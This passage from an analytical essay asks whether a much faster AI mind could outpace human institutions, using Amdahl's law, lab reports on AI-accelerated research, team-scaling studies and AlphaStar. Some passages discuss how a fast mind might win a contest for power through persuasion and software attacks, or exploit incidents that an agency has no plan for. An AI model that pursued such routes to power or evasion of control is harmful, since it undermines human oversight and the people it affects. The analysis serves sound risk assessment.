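The physical tests took 100 units of time each and the digital ones took one. A perfect chooser, with β = 1, needed 902 units to finish in the physical setting and 9.4 in the digital one. Both figures amount to about nine tests, so the gap comes mostly from the assumed length of each test. Luuk also made the hypotheses interact more in the physical setting, but that can explain little of the gap. The result shows how strongly test length can affect the pace of discovery, but we need evidence from real laboratories to know how long their tests must take.

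Luuk then required authorisation for the ten digital discoveries on which most others depended, making each take 20 times as long. The superintelligent researcher's time rose from 10.5 units to 51.5, and the ordinary researcher's from 90 to 146, so the speedup from better choices fell from 8.6 times to 2.8 times. This is the disproportionate effect of delays on an efficient agent that the paper warns of. But the superintelligent researcher lost less time than the ordinary one and still finished much sooner, so delays of this kind would narrow a lead without removing it.

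Luuk varied the researchers' skill at choosing tests, but not how fast they think. Only tests take time in the model, so a mind with the same β that thinks 50 times faster would gain nothing. This is an inference from the simulation's rules, and Luuk doesn't draw it.

We can add speed to the model by counting the time spent thinking. Suppose an ordinary researcher has to think for ten units of time before each test. In the digital setting, each step takes 11 units at human speed and 1.2 at 50 times human speed, which makes the work 9.2 times as fast. In the physical setting, each step takes 110 units at human speed and 100.2 at the higher speed, which makes the work 10% faster. A fast mind could also use its extra thought to choose better tests, which would raise its β. The ceiling on the gain from better choices would still apply, so even perfect choices would make it at most ten times as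 fast as an ordinary researcher.

### How a fast mind could wait less

Amdahl's law gives the speedup for a fixed plan, but a fast mind would often do better with a plan that has more thinking and less waiting. Suppose there are two ways to reach the goal of the 100-day project. The usual plan takes 60 days of thought and 40 of waiting. The other takes 900 days of thought, perhaps because it means going through decades of old records, but only 10 days of waiting. People would never choose the second plan, because it would take them 910 days. A mind at 50 times human speed would finish it in 28 days, compared with 41.2 for the usual plan. It would reach the goal 3.6 times as fast as people do, which is more than the 2.5-fold limit that Amdahl's law gives for the usual plan.

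The second plan becomes the better choice at any speed-up factor above 28. A much faster mind has time for plans that take more thought, so its plans may look strange to people who have only considered plans they had time to think through. In a contest for power, it would presumably prefer persuasion and software attacks to building an army. This is the best reply to Kelly, but it works only if a plan with little waiting exists, and nobody knows of one for learning whether a drug is safe to take for ten years.

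A fast mind could also shorten the wait by designing tests that reveal more. Suppose exactly one of 1,000 chemicals has a useful effect, and a test takes a week. Testing the chemicals one at a time would take about ten years on average. A faster method is to number them from 1 to 1,000 in binary, which takes ten digits, and prepare ten mixtures. The first mixture contains every chemical whose first digit is 1, the second contains every chemical whose second digit is 1, and so on. Writing 1 for each mixture that works and 0 for each that doesn't, in order, gives the number of the useful chemical. If the laboratory can test all ten mixtures at once, the search takes a week. The method fails if the chemicals interfere with one another or the tests are unreliable.

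Luuk considers this reply and answers that richer tests would reduce the number of experiments only by a constant factor, which the limit on better choices already covers. The second part isn't convincing. The perfect chooser needs about nine tests because each test in the model settles only one hypothesis. If each settled three, the 902 units would fall to about 300. Luuk argues more convincingly that researchers would also need time to validate a new method of testing before they could rely on it. The simulation also leaves out better instruments, which Luuk agrees could make later tests much faster.

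Running many tests at once saves time when they don't depend on one another, but it doesn't shorten any single test. If a new drug needs ten discoveries in sequence, each with a week-long test, the work takes at least ten weeks even with a thousand laboratories. Laboratories also cost money and need permits, so a mind whose only advantage is speed may have to acquire both first. A slower rival with more money might run more tests at once than the fast mind.

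The last reply is that some work, such as looking for flaws in software, needs no physical tests. Luuk accepts this and therefore recommends putting "physics in the loop", which means making the most important digital actions depend on something physical, such as keys held by several people. However, digital work can be slow. AI research is done almost entirely on computers, but its experiments are training runs, which can occupy thousands of processors for weeks. A fast mind trying to build a better one would have to wait for these experiments, and the question is how much this would slow it down.

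### What AI laboratories have measured

AI companies now use AI heavily in their own research, so their records offer some evidence on that question. In October 2026, Google DeepMind found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" (Google, *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, 2026). It also found that AI had automated some parts of the work while people remained involved. Decrypt reported the same month that AI wrote most of the lab's production code, but that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute.

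Amdahl's law shows how all this could be true together. If writing code used to take 30% of a project's time, doing it instantly would make the project only about 1.4 times as fast. The lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, nevertheless said in an interview that self-improvement was a major factor in its recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). The situation may have changed in the weeks between, or he may have counted any help that AI gives researchers. He gave no measurement of how much faster research had become.

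METR found a larger effect at Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's conclusion that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's contribution to research probably explained most of the change. Outsiders cannot easily check this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

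If METR is right, the researchers themselves must have sped up by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates a factor of roughly ten. Progress comes partly from using more computing power for training and partly from better methods. Growth in computing power didn't speed up, so better methods must have arrived perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding them takes experiments as well as labour. If the two matter equally, so that the rate of discovery grows with the square root of labour, the researchers' effective labour must have grown by a factor of four to nine. Cotra's estimate is higher because it allows for good ideas getting harder to find. Anthropic's staff informally put the factor at about 12.

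Cotra says this is more like letting each researcher live through ten days for every day outside than like giving each one a team of ten. That makes it the closest thing we have to an estimate of what a tenfold speed-up does for research. But the factor of ten was inferred from the overall rate of progress rather than measured directly, and it depends on the assumed square-root rule.

The choice of rule matters little at today's speeds but much more at higher ones. The table compares the square-root rule with Amdahl's law, with the share of thinking in Amdahl's law set at 76% so that the two agree at ten times human speed. Neither column accounts for ideas becoming harder to find.

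| Speed-up of researchers | Speed-up of discovery, square-root rule | Speed-up of discovery, Amdahl's law |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| 50 | 7.1 | 3.9 |
| 1,000 | 32 | 4.1 |

Under Amdahl's law, every project needs a fixed amount of waiting, whereas the square-root rule implies that researchers can always replace some experiments with more thought, for example by designing smaller experiments or studying old results more closely. This is the same disagreement as the one about choosing plans with less waiting. A speed superintelligence would transform AI research if the square-root rule holds however fast the thinking gets, but would do only slightly better than Anthropic's researchers supposedly do now if Amdahl's law holds.

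The evidence so far doesn't show which view is right. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) argues that a doubling of progress at Anthropic counts against the most extreme view, that extra labour barely helps without faster growth in computing. The doubling doesn't test the more moderate view that a shortage of computing power would cap the speed-up at several times today's pace. METR saw no sign of serious bottlenecks in the next 12 months but wasn't confident, and Anthropic removed its analysis of several specific bottlenecks.

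The amount of code that people write is an even weaker guide. Anthropic reports that its contributors merge eight times as much code a day as they did before AI, according to METR's list of research *Notes*. If half their time had gone to other work, and each piece of code still needed as much of that work as before, their output could at most have doubled. Either the other work limits output less than this assumes, or the extra code is worth less. Kwa argues, using standard economic assumptions, that coding agents alone have made individual researchers more than twice as productive. A comment on the argument suggests that people may be able to test more product ideas in code without finding good ones any more often.

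Anthropic's faster progress may have a different cause. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024) that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced models trained to reason at length. Anthropic's doubled in late 2025. Nobody credited OpenAI's speedup to AI agents, which weren't good enough yet, so Anthropic's may just come from adopting the same improvement in training later.

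### A sevenfold change in one measure

The most dramatic figure comes from OpenAI's record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of its training. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, published the record in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, and Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed it for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The record covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample from OpenAI's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

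This shows that OpenAI's models became better predictors much faster than before, but its researchers may not have done anything seven times as fast, because loss also falls when a company trains larger models on more data. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) offers an explanation that doesn't require AI to have sped up the research. OpenAI had failed to scale up this stage of training for two years. When it solved the problem, it could apply two years of ordinary human research all at once and use computing power that had built up in the meantime. Greg Brockman, the company's president, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition.

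Loss also leaves out a large part of what makes a model capable. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that loss doesn't depend on the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, which teaches models to solve problems and write code. According to Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capability, a difference due largely to reinforcement learning.

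The reverse can happen too. Two capability indices show no break in trend to match the sudden fall in OpenAI's loss. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes METR's tentative explanation, that models differ in how well they use a long stretch of output to work on a problem. A model can get better at predicting each next word without improving as much at using extra thinking time. The sevenfold figure doesn't contradict Google's finding, because it comes from a different company and measures one product of research, while Google assessed the whole process.

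### How to find out

The next year or two should test some of these explanations. If OpenAI was only catching up, its loss should decline more slowly again once it has used up the backlog. If Anthropic's doubling came from a single improvement in training, progress there should stay at its new rate. Continued acceleration at both companies, without faster growth in computing power, would be good evidence that AI is driving it.

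Even that wouldn't isolate speed, since the labs' AI systems are also getting better and more numerous. To isolate it, a laboratory would have to run an experiment, such as giving similar teams the same model at 1, 10 and 50 times human speed, with the same number of copies and the same computing budget for experiments, and timing how long each team takes to reach a set improvement. It would also need to record how much time each team spent thinking, coding and waiting for results. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) already tracks how researchers divide their time and how many experiments they run. The fastest team's result would be the most informative. If that team made discoveries four times as fast as the slowest, waiting would be close to a hard limit. If it made them seven times as fast, extra thought would still be replacing experiments. A drug laboratory could run the same trial,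 and would probably find a much lower limit.

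## Whether many slow people can do the work of one fast mind

An institution that can't think faster can put more people on a problem. How much this helps depends mainly on how well the problem can be divided among them.

Suppose a plan requires ten decisions that take a week each, and each depends on the result of the one before. This is serial work, and a team of any size needs ten weeks to finish it. A mind running at 50 times human speed needs about 1.4 days. Now suppose the job is to check 10,000 invoices for fraud, where each check takes a person an hour and doesn't affect any other. This is parallel work, which many workers can share. A thousand people finish in 10 hours, while the fast mind, which has to check the invoices one at a time, needs 200 hours.

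Most jobs fall between these extremes. Let W be the total hours of work in a job and D the hours in its longest chain of dependent steps. However many people share the job, they need at least D hours, while a single mind with a speed-up factor of s needs W/s. A crowd can therefore win only if

W/D > s.

For the invoices, W/D is 10,000, so enough people could beat any mind less than 10,000 times as fast as they are. For the ten decisions, the ratio is 1, so no number of people could beat a mind faster than they are. An inquiry with 2,000 hours of work and an 80-hour chain of decisions has a ratio of 25. Enough people could finish it before a mind running at 20 times human speed, but not before one running at 50 times.

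Extra people can speed up a chain of decisions by working in shifts. If a week means 40 working hours, teams working round the clock could make the ten decisions in 400 hours, or just under 17 days. A fast mind that also worked without rest would need eight hours, so it would still be 50 times as fast.

### Finding a way to divide the work

Some problems can't be usefully divided among many people. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) gives the example of cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change at each step according to their neighbours. In the hard cases, the only way to learn the thousandth state is to work through the 999 before it. The paper also lists some physical systems and some kinds of sequential decision-making.

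Other jobs look indivisible until somebody finds a way to split them. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes setting 16 AI agents to write a compiler, a program that turns source code into instructions a computer can run. While the compiler was failing hundreds of separate tests, each agent could fix a different one. Then the agents moved on to a single giant task, compiling the core of the Linux operating system. Every agent hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' changes, so 16 agents achieved no more than one. Carlini solved this by having an existing compiler handle most of the files and the agents' compiler handle a random few, which gave each agent different bugs to find. An institution facing a fast mind would need people who can find divisions like this, and looking for one may itself be serial work.

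According to Kimi, the AI service of the Chinese company Moonshot AI, its K2.5 model can direct up to 100 sub-agents and finish up to 4.5 times as fast as a single agent. A later version directs up to 300, but Kimi's *Agent Swarm Capabilities* still gives 4.5 times as the largest speedup. On tasks with that speedup, one agent running 4.5 times as fast would have finished as soon as the swarm. In training, Kimi's engineers count only "critical steps", which are the directing agent's steps plus those of the slowest sub-agent at each stage. This count is the D in the formula above.

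Gao, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *SwarmBench*, compared ten models at directing sub-agents. They defined parallelism gain as the time the work would have taken in sequence, divided by the time it actually took. Kimi K2.5 kept the most sub-agents running at once, but Gemini 3 Flash saved more time with a moderate number. They conclude that the time saved depends more on avoiding repeated work and needless waiting than on how many agents are running.

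### What extra people cost

Frederick Brooks, who managed the development of a large IBM operating system in the 1960s, concluded that "adding manpower to a late software project makes it later". The usual explanation of Brooks's law, as *Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* (2016) notes, is that larger teams have to spend more effort on coordination. Newcomers also have to learn the project from people who are already behind schedule.

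A team of n people contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs who may need to talk to each other, which is 45 pairs for ten people and 499,500 for a thousand. Suppose each member spends 1% of the working week keeping up with each colleague. The team then does as much useful work as

n × [1 − 0.01(n − 1)]

people working undisturbed. This peaks at 25.5 with a team of 50, and a team of 101 does nothing but talk. Large organisations avoid this by having managers pass on summaries, so that each person deals with only a few others. But each summary leaves something out, and each layer of managers adds delay.

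Handovers also take time. If the people making the ten decisions in shifts spend the first two hours of every eight reading their predecessors' notes, they do 18 useful hours of work a day, and the decisions take 22 days instead of 17. If the problem takes more than eight hours to understand, they never make any progress. A fast mind can keep the whole problem in memory throughout, as far as its capacity allows.

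Studies that tested Brooks's law on records from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, have reached opposite conclusions. Some found that people in larger teams tended to produce less, while others used similar data and found that team output grew at least in proportion to team size (Gote, 2022, *Big Data = Big Insights?*). Gote's own analysis supported Brooks's law. *Oops!... I did it again* (2025) repeated the main part of that analysis with four different tools and found a negative link between team size and productivity each time.

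The link may be strong. *Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* reports an earlier study in which code changes per developer were inversely proportional to team size to the power 0.75. If so, a team 16 times as large would make only twice as many changes (16^0.25 = 2). But that study counted anyone who had contributed even once in the past 295 days as a member. Popular projects attract many casual contributors, who lower the average without slowing anyone down. *Revisiting Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* (2024) describes a study in which productivity was higher when a few developers did most of the work and others helped occasionally. Brooks called a similar arrangement a surgical team, with one surgeon and several assistants.

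Science may have a similar problem. In the online discussion of *Superintelligence 5*, one reader calculated that significant advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000. The number of scientists grew by about as much, so the total hardly changed. The reader blamed poor organisation, since a field has limited attention for new work. Others replied that earlier scientists had made the easy discoveries. A fast mind working alone would avoid much of the problem if poor organisation is the cause, but not if the easy discoveries are gone, because the remaining ones would be as hard for it as for everyone else.

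AI agents allow a cleaner test than human teams because experimenters can fix the total amount of thinking. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu et al., 2025) gave single agents and teams the same overall budget, so an agent working alone got more rounds of reasoning than each member of a team. This is rather like comparing one fast mind with several slow ones. In a planning game based on Minecraft, all four kinds of team did 39% to 70% worse than the single agent. One agent can build a certain wall in three steps: look up the recipe, place the stone and craft the wall. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, which every agent could already see. Only the third agent did anything useful, and the messages between them used up part of the budget.

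### What a group has that one mind may lack

Katja Grace argues in *Superintelligence 5* that a speed superintelligence can do anything a comparable collective can, at least as well. A collective has to split up the task and communicate more, and it can't produce any single result as quickly. For example, a person working at ten times normal speed finds a fact on the internet ten times as fast, while ten people searching at once are only a bit faster than one.

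The argument works because a fast mind can do several people's jobs in turn. At 50 times human speed, it can spend 72 seconds of each clock hour on each of 50 jobs, and every job then gets a full hour of thought. Fifty people can't merge into one fast thinker. But even working day and night, a mind at that speed does only about as much work as 200 people, so a ministry with 5,000 staff would still be faster at any job that divides well enough.

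Grace herself offers the counterexample that groups often contain people with different knowledge and approaches, and may think more productively than any one person could. She replies that a single fast system could also take different approaches at different times.

Some evidence supports both the counterexample and the reply. In the experiments by Kim and colleagues, teams with an agent in charge scored 81% higher on financial analysis than single agents with the same budget. The single agents followed one line of enquiry after another and didn't explore widely enough. They had enough rounds of reasoning to try something else, but didn't use them well.

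Lyu, Yin and Zhang (2026), in *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?*, found that a single agent can get some of a team's variety by starting over. Their agents had to write whole programs, which the experimenters scored with hidden tests. On randomly chosen tasks, agents that could delegate passed about 1 to 5 percentage points more of the tests than agents working alone, at 2.6 to 3.8 times the cost, but at equal cost the agent working alone did at least as well.

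Sub-agents helped more on hard tasks, and one likely reason is that each began with an empty conversation. Lyu and colleagues gave single agents the same benefit by clearing their conversations every three hours and letting them continue from their own code. In one comparison, an agent that kept its old conversation spent an hour on the only unfinished item in its notes, and six hours later it passed no more tests than before. Agents that started afresh reread the manual and passed 10 to 20 more tests within half an hour. In the other five comparisons, the agents that started afresh progressed faster at first but finished at about the same level as those that kept their conversations.

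A fast mind that starts a problem afresh still has the same education. A ministry that employs a tax lawyer, a native speaker of Farsi and a former smuggler can draw on knowledge that the fast mind would have to spend subjective time acquiring. The fast mind could learn tax law from books, but it probably couldn't learn everything the smuggler knows that way.

A group can also be more accurate than one mind if its members make independent errors. If five reviewers are each right 80% of the time and their errors are unrelated, the majority will be right 94% of the time. A mind that is right 80% of the time doesn't improve by reviewing its own plan five times if it makes the same mistake each time. An institution gets this benefit only if its reviewers think differently, which is unlikely if they all trained at the same academy. Someone also has to compare their answers. When Kim and colleagues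 joined the answers of agents that had worked separately, without comparing them, the result was 35% worse than a single agent's on a test of web research.

### Thinking stored in procedures

Organisations are slow compared with the people in them, but they can still react quickly. Grace's example is a thief who takes chewing gum from a branch of the American chain Target. An employee can try to stop the thief as fast as any individual could protect their own gum, because managers have already decided where to put staff, what to tell them and how to reward them. Those decisions may have taken months or years.

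Procedures can mostly be prepared in parallel, which suits a large organisation. A thousand officials could write 10,000 emergency plans, at ten hours each, in 100 hours. A single mind at 50 times human speed would need 2,000 hours. When an emergency comes, someone only has to recognise it and look up the plan, so even a slow institution can respond in minutes with a well-considered answer.

Planning responses in advance fails in situations nobody foresaw. Suppose an agency has plans for 95% of incidents and responds to those in two minutes, but needs three days to decide what to do about the rest. Its average response time is then more than three and a half hours, almost all of it due to the 5% without a plan. An intelligent opponent would try to cause an incident the agency has no plan for, just as it would look for a gap in a reactor's shutdown rules.

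A procedure can also do harm when a new situation looks like a familiar one. Before September 2001, American airlines trained their crews to cooperate with hijackers, because hijackers had usually wanted to land and negotiate. On 11 September the hijackers meant to crash the planes, so cooperating could not save anyone. Passengers on the fourth plane learned by telephone what had happened to the others, and they fought back within half an hour of the hijacking, far sooner than the airlines could have written a new policy. An organisation can gain some of this flexibility by letting people on the spot depart from the rules, but those people then have to decide without the thinking that went into the rules.

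### Three companies with the same computing power

Speed and numbers may both matter in AI research, where companies hope to run huge numbers of fast AI researchers. In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland (2025) estimate the effect of speed and numbers by imagining three companies. Each has the same total computing power, equal to ten million of Nvidia's H100 chips running for a year.

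| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Time to work | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Quality of staff | No one above today's median | Like a leading AI company's | All world-class |

AutomatedCorp is an imagined company with 200,000 copies of an AI researcher, each as good as the best human and 50 times as fast. Each copy would do 50 years of work in one calendar year. Greenblatt and Lifland tell readers to ignore the very long experiments that 50 real years would allow.

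They guess that NormalCorp would need at most about a tenth of its year to match everything SlowCorp achieved. The step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp is similar, so it should also make algorithmic progress (the discovery of better methods) at least ten times faster. Their best guess is about 20 times.

SlowCorp has a fifth of NormalCorp's staff, and AutomatedCorp has 50 times NormalCorp's staff. The multiples differ because each extra researcher adds less as a company grows. Greenblatt and Lifland treat labour as growing with staff to the power 0.7 between 800 and 4,000 people, and to the power 0.3 between 4,000 and 200,000. Since 5^0.7 is about 3.1 and 50^0.3 is about 3.2, the two changes in staff have nearly equal effects on labour.

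These exponents also show how many people are needed to make up for a lack of speed. If a 50-fold speed-up multiplies each researcher's labour by 50, then with an exponent of 0.7, NormalCorp would need 50^(1/0.7), or 267, times as many staff to match the speed-up, which is over a million researchers. With an exponent of 0.3, it would need 460,000 times as many, or 1.8 billion.

### How much of the gain comes from speed

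AutomatedCorp's researchers are better and more numerous as well as faster, so speed can't take all the credit for the factor of 20. To separate the three causes, suppose that progress grows with effective labour to some power a, because computing power is fixed. Let q be how many times as much labour a researcher of AutomatedCorp's quality is worth. Then

20 = (50 × 3.2 × q)^a,

where 50 is the effect of speed and 3.2 the effect of extra staff. The table shows how the factor of 20 divides for three values of q. The three gains in each row multiply to give 20, apart from rounding.

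| Worth of better researchers (q) | Gain from speed | Gain from numbers | Gain from quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no difference) | 10 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 7.6 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 4.9 | 1.6 | 2.5 |

On these assumptions, speed alone would make progress about five to ten times as fast. This estimate assumes 4,000 fast researchers, and a single mind at 50 times human speed would add little to a company of that size. Only part of the 50-fold speed-up is faster thinking, because Greenblatt and Lifland also include a factor of three for working day and night and an allowance for better coordination and for passing easy tasks to quicker, weaker models.

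### Whether speeding up mirrors slowing down

The estimate assumes that speeding research up has about the same effect as slowing it down, in reverse. Greenblatt and Lifland defend this by imagining aliens who have about as much computing power as we do, but who think 50 times more slowly and whose researchers are only as good as our median researcher. If the aliens considered the same three companies, their NormalCorp would be like our SlowCorp, and their AutomatedCorp would be something like our NormalCorp. They would be wrong to assume that faster researchers would hardly help, and we shouldn't assume it either unless we have some particular reason to think we are better placed than they are.

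Greenblatt and Lifland discuss an objection that compares research to growing wheat. A farm with a hundredth of its usual water would grow far less wheat, but a hundred times as much water would hardly help. AI companies already try to balance spending on staff and computing power, so extra labour might be wasted like the extra water. Greenblatt and Lifland reply that the computing power used in AI research grew more than ten-million-fold in 12 years without becoming useless, so progress can't depend that closely on keeping the two in balance. Their reply is less convincing if progress depends on experiments with models near the largest size, because those became more expensive as computing power grew.

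SlowCorp might also do badly for reasons that have no counterpart at AutomatedCorp. A week is too short for people to settle into a project. Today's research methods suit today's mix of labour and computing power, and a company that had always had very little labour would have developed different ones. Losing the few best researchers may also hurt more than gaining thousands like them would help. Greenblatt and Lifland also assume that the AI copies think differently enough from one another to find the best ideas, which sets aside Grace's counterexample.

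A more serious difficulty is that the aliens could find out that they were slow. Suppose a project takes us 76 days of thinking and 24 days of waiting for experiments. The aliens would need 3,800 days of thinking and the same 24 of waiting, so they would spend more than 99% of their time thinking. Reaching our speed would let them finish the project 38 times faster, whereas another 50-fold speed-up in thinking would let us finish only 3.9 times faster, by Amdahl's law. We could therefore learn something about how much we would gain from thinking faster by measuring how long researchers wait, though we would learn less if they could replace slow experiments with more thought. Greenblatt and Lifland accept that such an analysis could break the symmetry, but doubt that anyone can do it reliably without experiments on labour itself.

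### Measuring the exchange rate

Researchers need to measure how many workers it takes to match one worker of a given speed. If n copies of an AI model do as well by a deadline as one copy running s times as fast, the exponent is log s / log n. Kimi's best case, in which 100 agents saved as much time as a 4.5-fold speed-up, would give an exponent of 0.33, close to the lower one in Greenblatt and Lifland's estimate. However, Kimi's figure comes from web searches, and the fastest runs may not have used all 100 agents.

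Experimenters could measure this without faster chips. If a task takes place entirely on a computer that waits for the agent, giving one agent 50 times as long is the same as running it 50 times as fast. They could give groups of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 copies the same deadline, then find how much longer a single copy needs to match each group's score. Lyu and colleagues already scored unfinished programs every five or ten minutes, which is enough to make this comparison for small teams. The tasks should range from long lists of independent checks to long chains of decisions, and some groups should mix different models to measure the effect of diversity.

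Human organisations need their own measurements, since people can't share their notes as easily as copies of a program can. An experiment could give teams of 5, 50 and 500 people one day to plan a campaign, and give individuals of similar ability 5, 10 or 50 days to plan the same one. A country with a million analysts could match a mind running at about 16,000 times human speed if the exponent were 0.7, but only 63 times human speed if it were 0.3.

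## What happens when a faster party meets a slower one in real time

Many contests have no turns and no common deadline. A share price moves or an army advances whether or not a participant has finished thinking. In these contests, a faster party can respond sooner, act more often, or put more thought into each action. Differences in speed usually come with differences in judgment, but some games and markets let us separate their effects.

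### Small fast models against large slow ones

In *Win Fast or Lose Slow*, Kang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had language models play the video game Street Fighter and trade shares in a simulated market. In both tests, replying slowly put a model at a disadvantage. The models were all from the Qwen2.5 family and had between 1.5 and 14 billion parameters. The larger ones generally gave better answers but took longer.

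Kang and colleagues also sped up a single model by storing its numbers less precisely. Using 8 bits per number instead of 16 makes a model faster and barely changes its answers. Using 4 bits makes it faster still but often makes its answers much worse, so they used 4 bits only in some layers. The table shows how lower-precision versions of a 3-billion-parameter model did in Street Fighter against the 16-bit version, which took 349 milliseconds to reply.

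| Share of layers at 4 bits | Time to reply | Matches won against the 16-bit version |
|---|---|---|
| None (all at 8 bits) | 222 ms | 72.5% |
| 20% | 207 ms | 77.5% |
| 30% | 200 ms | 80% |
| 40% | 192 ms | 62.5% |
| 60% | 178 ms | 12.5% |
| 80% | 153 ms | 0% |

The first row comes closest to a test of pure speed. The model replied 1.6 times as fast with nearly the same judgment, and it won 29 of 40 matches. The next two rows add at most three wins, which could be luck. In the rows after that, the model's worse answers outweighed its gain in speed.

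Street Fighter characters can perform only about five actions a second, so replying in less than 200 milliseconds brings no benefit. The 3-billion-parameter model played best, although it was neither the fastest nor the one with the best judgment. The smallest model replied in 142 milliseconds but rated lower because it had worse judgment and couldn't use its extra speed. The 8-bit version of the 7-billion-parameter model took 394 milliseconds and also rated lower.

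The trading test used one day's prices for Nvidia and Amazon shares. Whenever the gap between buying and selling prices passed a threshold, the models had to decide whether to trade, and the simulated exchange gave better prices to those that responded sooner. The 14-billion-parameter model took 1,302 milliseconds at 16-bit precision and made a profit of 17.2% on the day. At 8 bits it took 801 milliseconds and made 23.1%, and with a fifth of its layers at 4 bits it took 713 milliseconds and made 26.5%. Further compression cut the response time to 623 milliseconds, but profit fell to 12.9%. At 558 milliseconds, compression had degraded the model so much that it made no profit.

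The 7-billion-parameter model lost money in all three versions that Kang and colleagues list. It lost 3.3% when it took 619 milliseconds and 12.9% when it took 394. If a trader makes n trades an hour and gains e on each, on average, the hourly profit is

n × e.

A faster trader can make more trades, and in this test it also got a better price on each one. But if its choices are so bad that it still loses money on the average trade, trading more often makes it lose money faster.

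The direction of these results is more trustworthy than their size. No real trader could expect to make 26% in a day, and the prices came from 5 August 2024, when markets worldwide were in turmoil. Luck also seems to have played a large part, since the 7-billion-parameter model's loss fell from 12.9% to 7.3% when it replied eight milliseconds sooner with slightly worse answers. Simulated profits are also often too high. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) found that only 47 of 80 studies of AI trading agents explicitly reported transaction costs.

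### AlphaStar and the limits on its hands

StarCraft II requires more planning than Street Fighter. Players build an economy, scout for the enemy and command sometimes hundreds of units at once. In December 2018, DeepMind's program AlphaStar won all ten matches against the professionals TLO and MaNa. Many observers complained that it had won by controlling its units faster and more precisely than any person could.

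DeepMind had limited the program's speed. Oriol Vinyals, one of its creators, said online that it could take up to 600 actions a minute over any five seconds, and up to 300 over a full minute. Professionals can reach similar rates. But *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* (Korzekwa, 2019) showed why comparing these rates is misleading. In the second match against MaNa, AlphaStar averaged 180 actions a minute to MaNa's 270, and its five-second peak was 495 to MaNa's 615. MaNa reached that peak early in the game by switching between groups of units without giving them new orders, while AlphaStar reached its peak in battle, when each action mattered.

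Korzekwa then examined 15 matches between professionals and found that their activity in battle usually peaked at 200 to 350 actions a minute. AlphaStar reached nearly 500 or more in every match it won against MaNa. Korzekwa concluded that AlphaStar had probably won through speed, but that this was harder to prove than many critics thought. AlphaStar could also see the whole map at once, while people have to move a camera around it. In January 2019, MaNa beat a version that had to use a camera, though that version had also trained only half as much.

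DeepMind then tightened the limits, restricting a version to a camera view and at most 22 actions in five seconds (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019, *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*). It took about 110 milliseconds to respond to what it saw, and it often looked only about three times a second. This version placed above 99.8% of ranked human players. When it played Terran, one of the game's three sides, it averaged 183 effective actions a minute to its human opponents' 174, and it peaked at 571 to their 873. Its rate of action therefore can't explain most of its success, though it could still aim more precisely than people in some situations.

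The limited version of AlphaStar couldn't beat the very best players, according to Rock Paper Shotgun's *We spoke to Google about their AI*. It ranked in the top 0.15% of about 90,000 players in its region, or roughly the top 135. We can't attribute the difference from the earlier 10–0 record to speed alone, because the camera, the training and the opponents had changed too. In DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), TLO says the program's control "doesn't feel superhuman", but he had helped set the limits and was an author of the research paper. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that there is no agreed standard of fairness for such matches.

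A smaller experiment in the same paper gives better evidence about speed. Vinyals and colleagues trained separate agents under different limits and rated each against the same set of test opponents. The last column of the table gives each agent's score against the agent with the standard limit, as implied by their ratings.

| Limit on actions | Rating | Implied score against the standard agent |
|---|---|---|
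| 10% of standard | 1,145 | 9% |
| 25% | 1,419 | 33% |
| 50% | 1,536 | 49% |
| Standard | 1,540 | 50% |
| 200% | 1,411 | 32% |
| No limit | 1,392 | 30% |

Halving the limit on agents' actions made almost no difference, but cutting it to a tenth did a lot of harm. Agents allowed to act faster than the standard limit also did worse. Vinyals and colleagues suggest that these agents may have spent their training perfecting their control of individual units and learned fewer strategies. If so, the higher limit hurt their learning, and a fully trained agent might still benefit if its limit were suddenly raised.

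The agent limited to a tenth of the standard could act only about once every 2.3 seconds. Its rating was still 542 points above that of the game's built-in elite opponent, which implies a score of 96%. Slowing down a player that has not prepared for it can have a much larger effect. In *AI Alignment via Slow Substrates*, Lester Leong delayed a language model's replies in StarCraft II. Against the easiest built-in opponent, the model won all 10 games without the delay and none of 10 when each reply took about 31 seconds longer. A commenter objected that the model had never learned to play slowly. A player that had learned this might rely on automatic defences and build a stronger economy. Similarly, an institution that expects a faster opponent can work out its responses in advance, as organisations already do with emergency procedures.

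### Races in which everyone knows the right move

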